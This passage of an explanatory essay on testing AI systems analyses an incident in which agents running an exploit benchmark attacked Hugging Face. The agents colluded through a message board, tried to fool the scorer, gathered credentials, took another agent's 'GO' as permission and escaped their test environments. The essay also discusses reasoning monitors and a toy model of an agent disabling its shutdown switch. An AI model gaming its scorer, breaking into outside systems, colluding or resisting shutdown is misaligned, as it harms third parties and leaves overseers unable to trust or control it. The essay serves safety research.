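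Early coverage, including a July article by Fortune (2026), reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names looking up solutions as a main cause. The independent investigators found that the agents were more often trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The accounts partly agree, since 97 of the 100 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

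Many agents had already worked out the answers they were supposed to find. They kept going because they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Predicting the scoring more accurately would have removed their main reason for the attack, but it wouldn't have made them honest.

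The agents were reasoning instrumentally on a large scale. They attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer so that they could pass the test. Sixty-six of the 100 also showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or infrastructure for the group, which resembles the instrumental goal of resource acquisition that Bostrom described. This didn't require a long-term goal, since each agent had only one test to pass.

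That is a problem for Drexler, since he recommends something close to a bounded task in a separate environment. He could reply that these agents weren't efficient services. OpenAI says the incident was driven mainly by agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that they rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. A translation system that kept working for days after finishing its text wouldn't fit his description either. But the incident shows that even when an agent's task is narrow, developers have to limit the resources it uses and the actions it will take to complete the task.

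The agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks and the same problem, which probably made collusion easier. But some agents read the board, decided that the attack was wrong and refused to help.

### What component tests could have anticipated

The incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a component test that measures one ability. The agents had plenty of that ability. The other factors behind the incident differ in how easily testers could have found them by examining one agent at a time.

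| Ingredient | Could a test of one agent reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into computers | Yes, this is what ExploitGym measures |
| Cheating on an impossible task instead of stopping | Yes, if testers set an impossible task and allow enough time |
| Following orders from other agents | Yes, if testers send it invented messages |
| Finding a hidden way to communicate | Sometimes, but it may be rare in any one agent |
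| Dividing work and making sacrifices for a group | Probably not without other agents that can respond |

The second test would have been especially useful. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environments, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

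The third test might have revealed another weakness. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't allow it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Testers could reproduce that situation with a single agent and a false message.

The number of agents matters more for the fourth ingredient. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to communicate. Testers who ran it 50 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no discoveries, but in a group of 20,000 they should expect about 20. Even one can be enough, because the agent that makes it can leave messages for the others. Developers may therefore learn very little about what a large group will do from a rate that seems negligible in a test.

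It is harder to see how anyone could have predicted the scale of the cooperation from separate tests. The tests might have shown that an agent was persistent, skilled and helpful to its peers, but not that hundreds of agents would organise research projects together. An overall intelligence score wouldn't have shown this either if it came from one agent working alone.

OpenAI also had some direct evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. A team had noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know the agents were communicating, so testing resumed after a partial fix. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses to check models' written reasoning, which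 were not running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

### Precision and relevance

Researchers could build models that include groups, people and everything else that might matter, but each addition makes a model harder to solve. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a model would have to include to test one argument that AI could cause human extinction.

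The argument extends Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The argument's conclusion is that pursuing virtually any stated goal to the extreme would kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this is true, or on whether an AI could ever pursue a goal that far. They identify what a model needs in order to represent each step of the argument.

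| Step in the argument | What the model must include | Example of a model that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People can't state their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" made up of simpler things | One in which the agent's two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a badly stated goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings | An environment the agent can change or take apart almost anywhere | A virtual conference venue full of fixed objects |
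| Extreme disruption would cause extinction | An outcome that represents extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe |
| A powerful agent would get around restrictions | At least one realistic way to do so | A copy of Earth built in the game *Minecraft* |

For the last step, the model could include other agents that respond flexibly, let the agent copy itself, place all the agent's restrictions inside the environment, where the agent could tamper with them, or include effects the designers don't know about.

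These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Kovarik and colleagues compare them to the requirements for evaluating the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still can't be used to evaluate this claim, even if it is accurate in every other way. A model in which the Moon moves might still be inadequate, for example because it leaves out the Moon's size.

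Each condition adds complexity for a different reason. A model that represents a person with one variable, alive or dead, has two states, while a model that builds the person from 100 parts that can each be on or off has about 10³⁰, and the modeller has to decide which of those count as being alive. Letting the agent alter any part multiplies the actions it can take. Representing extinction requires modelling what people need to survive, including indirect needs such as food and a suitable climate. When there are other agents, the best action depends on how they respond, and the number of agents can change if the agent can copy itself.

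Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. The modeller must have tried to represent the real situation reasonably accurately. For a rigorous theoretical answer, excellent experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions.

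The switch example has the opposite problem. It is easy to solve, but its units of reward are basic elements of the model, the agent can alter only the switch, and nobody in it can die. The agent's list of plans also comes from outside its world, so the agent can't add to it. The example can show exactly how a longer horizon makes an agent resist shutdown, but not whether such an agent would cause extinction.

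Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the risk of extinction from AI might be invisible to current science, because a sufficiently complete model may be too complex to analyse and experiments may require building increasingly powerful AI. They don't prove this. Their argument also concerns a very large harm, and researchers can study whether agents resist shutdown, or whether a group of them will break into a company, without modelling extinction.

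Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might divide the question into independent problems and learn something by studying each in a manageable model, but not every problem in the loop is independent. The forecaster's accuracy can be studied separately because it doesn't depend on what the comparator does with the forecast. The planning horizon, however, also depends on how many times the controller uses the comparator, so someone who studied only the comparator would understand that part correctly but still be wrong about the system.

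### Trials of the whole system

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by testing a complete system, but they give up some precision to do so.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow model, such as the switch example | What follows from stated assumptions, and exactly when | Anything the assumptions leave out |
| A test of one component, such as the forecaster | What that part can do, or tends to do, under the test's conditions | What it does when connected to other parts |
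| A trial of the whole system, such as running the loop | What that system did in that setting | Rare events, other settings and often the cause |

A defender of studying components can point out that a trial of the loop with six passes would find nothing wrong. Nothing in the loop is random, so it would leave its switch alone every time. Repeating the trial a thousand times would make the result look more reassuring, but the system would be no safer with seven passes. The narrow model shows in advance where the behaviour changes.

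If a trial with seven passes went wrong, testers would learn only that the system had disabled its switch. To learn why, they would still need to change the parts. The loop would leave the switch alone if they limited it to six passes, lowered the forecaster's estimate of the danger to 0.05, or removed the controller's access to the switch. Only the first and third changes would be sensible repairs, since the second makes the system safer by making its forecast wrong. A description of the components helps testers tell these changes apart.

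Real trials have the same problem. The ExploitGym run was much closer to a whole-system trial than an ordinary test of one agent. It revealed a serious danger, but did so by harming another company. The three investigators then spent six days on the evidence and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that it sometimes made mistakes. They couldn't run the main model, and their investigation didn't cover how training had produced its behaviour.

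The result also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. A trial with that set-up might therefore have missed the danger that appeared without it. The comparison changes both the software and the instructions, so it can't show how much each contributes.

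Researchers can combine the two approaches by changing one part while the rest of the system keeps running. For example, they could give groups of agents the same impossible tasks, let only some groups communicate through a message board, and vary the agents' budgets separately. If agents attacked outside systems only when they had both a message board and a large budget, the experiment would reveal a danger that testing either one alone would miss. Developers would also learn that removing either one could prevent the attack. The researchers would need secure environments and simulated targets, since getting an accurate result wouldn't justify letting agents break into a real company's systems.

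Investigators would also need access to the models. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, investigators could check whether an agent cheats because training rewarded cheating, because its task is impossible, or because another agent tells it to.
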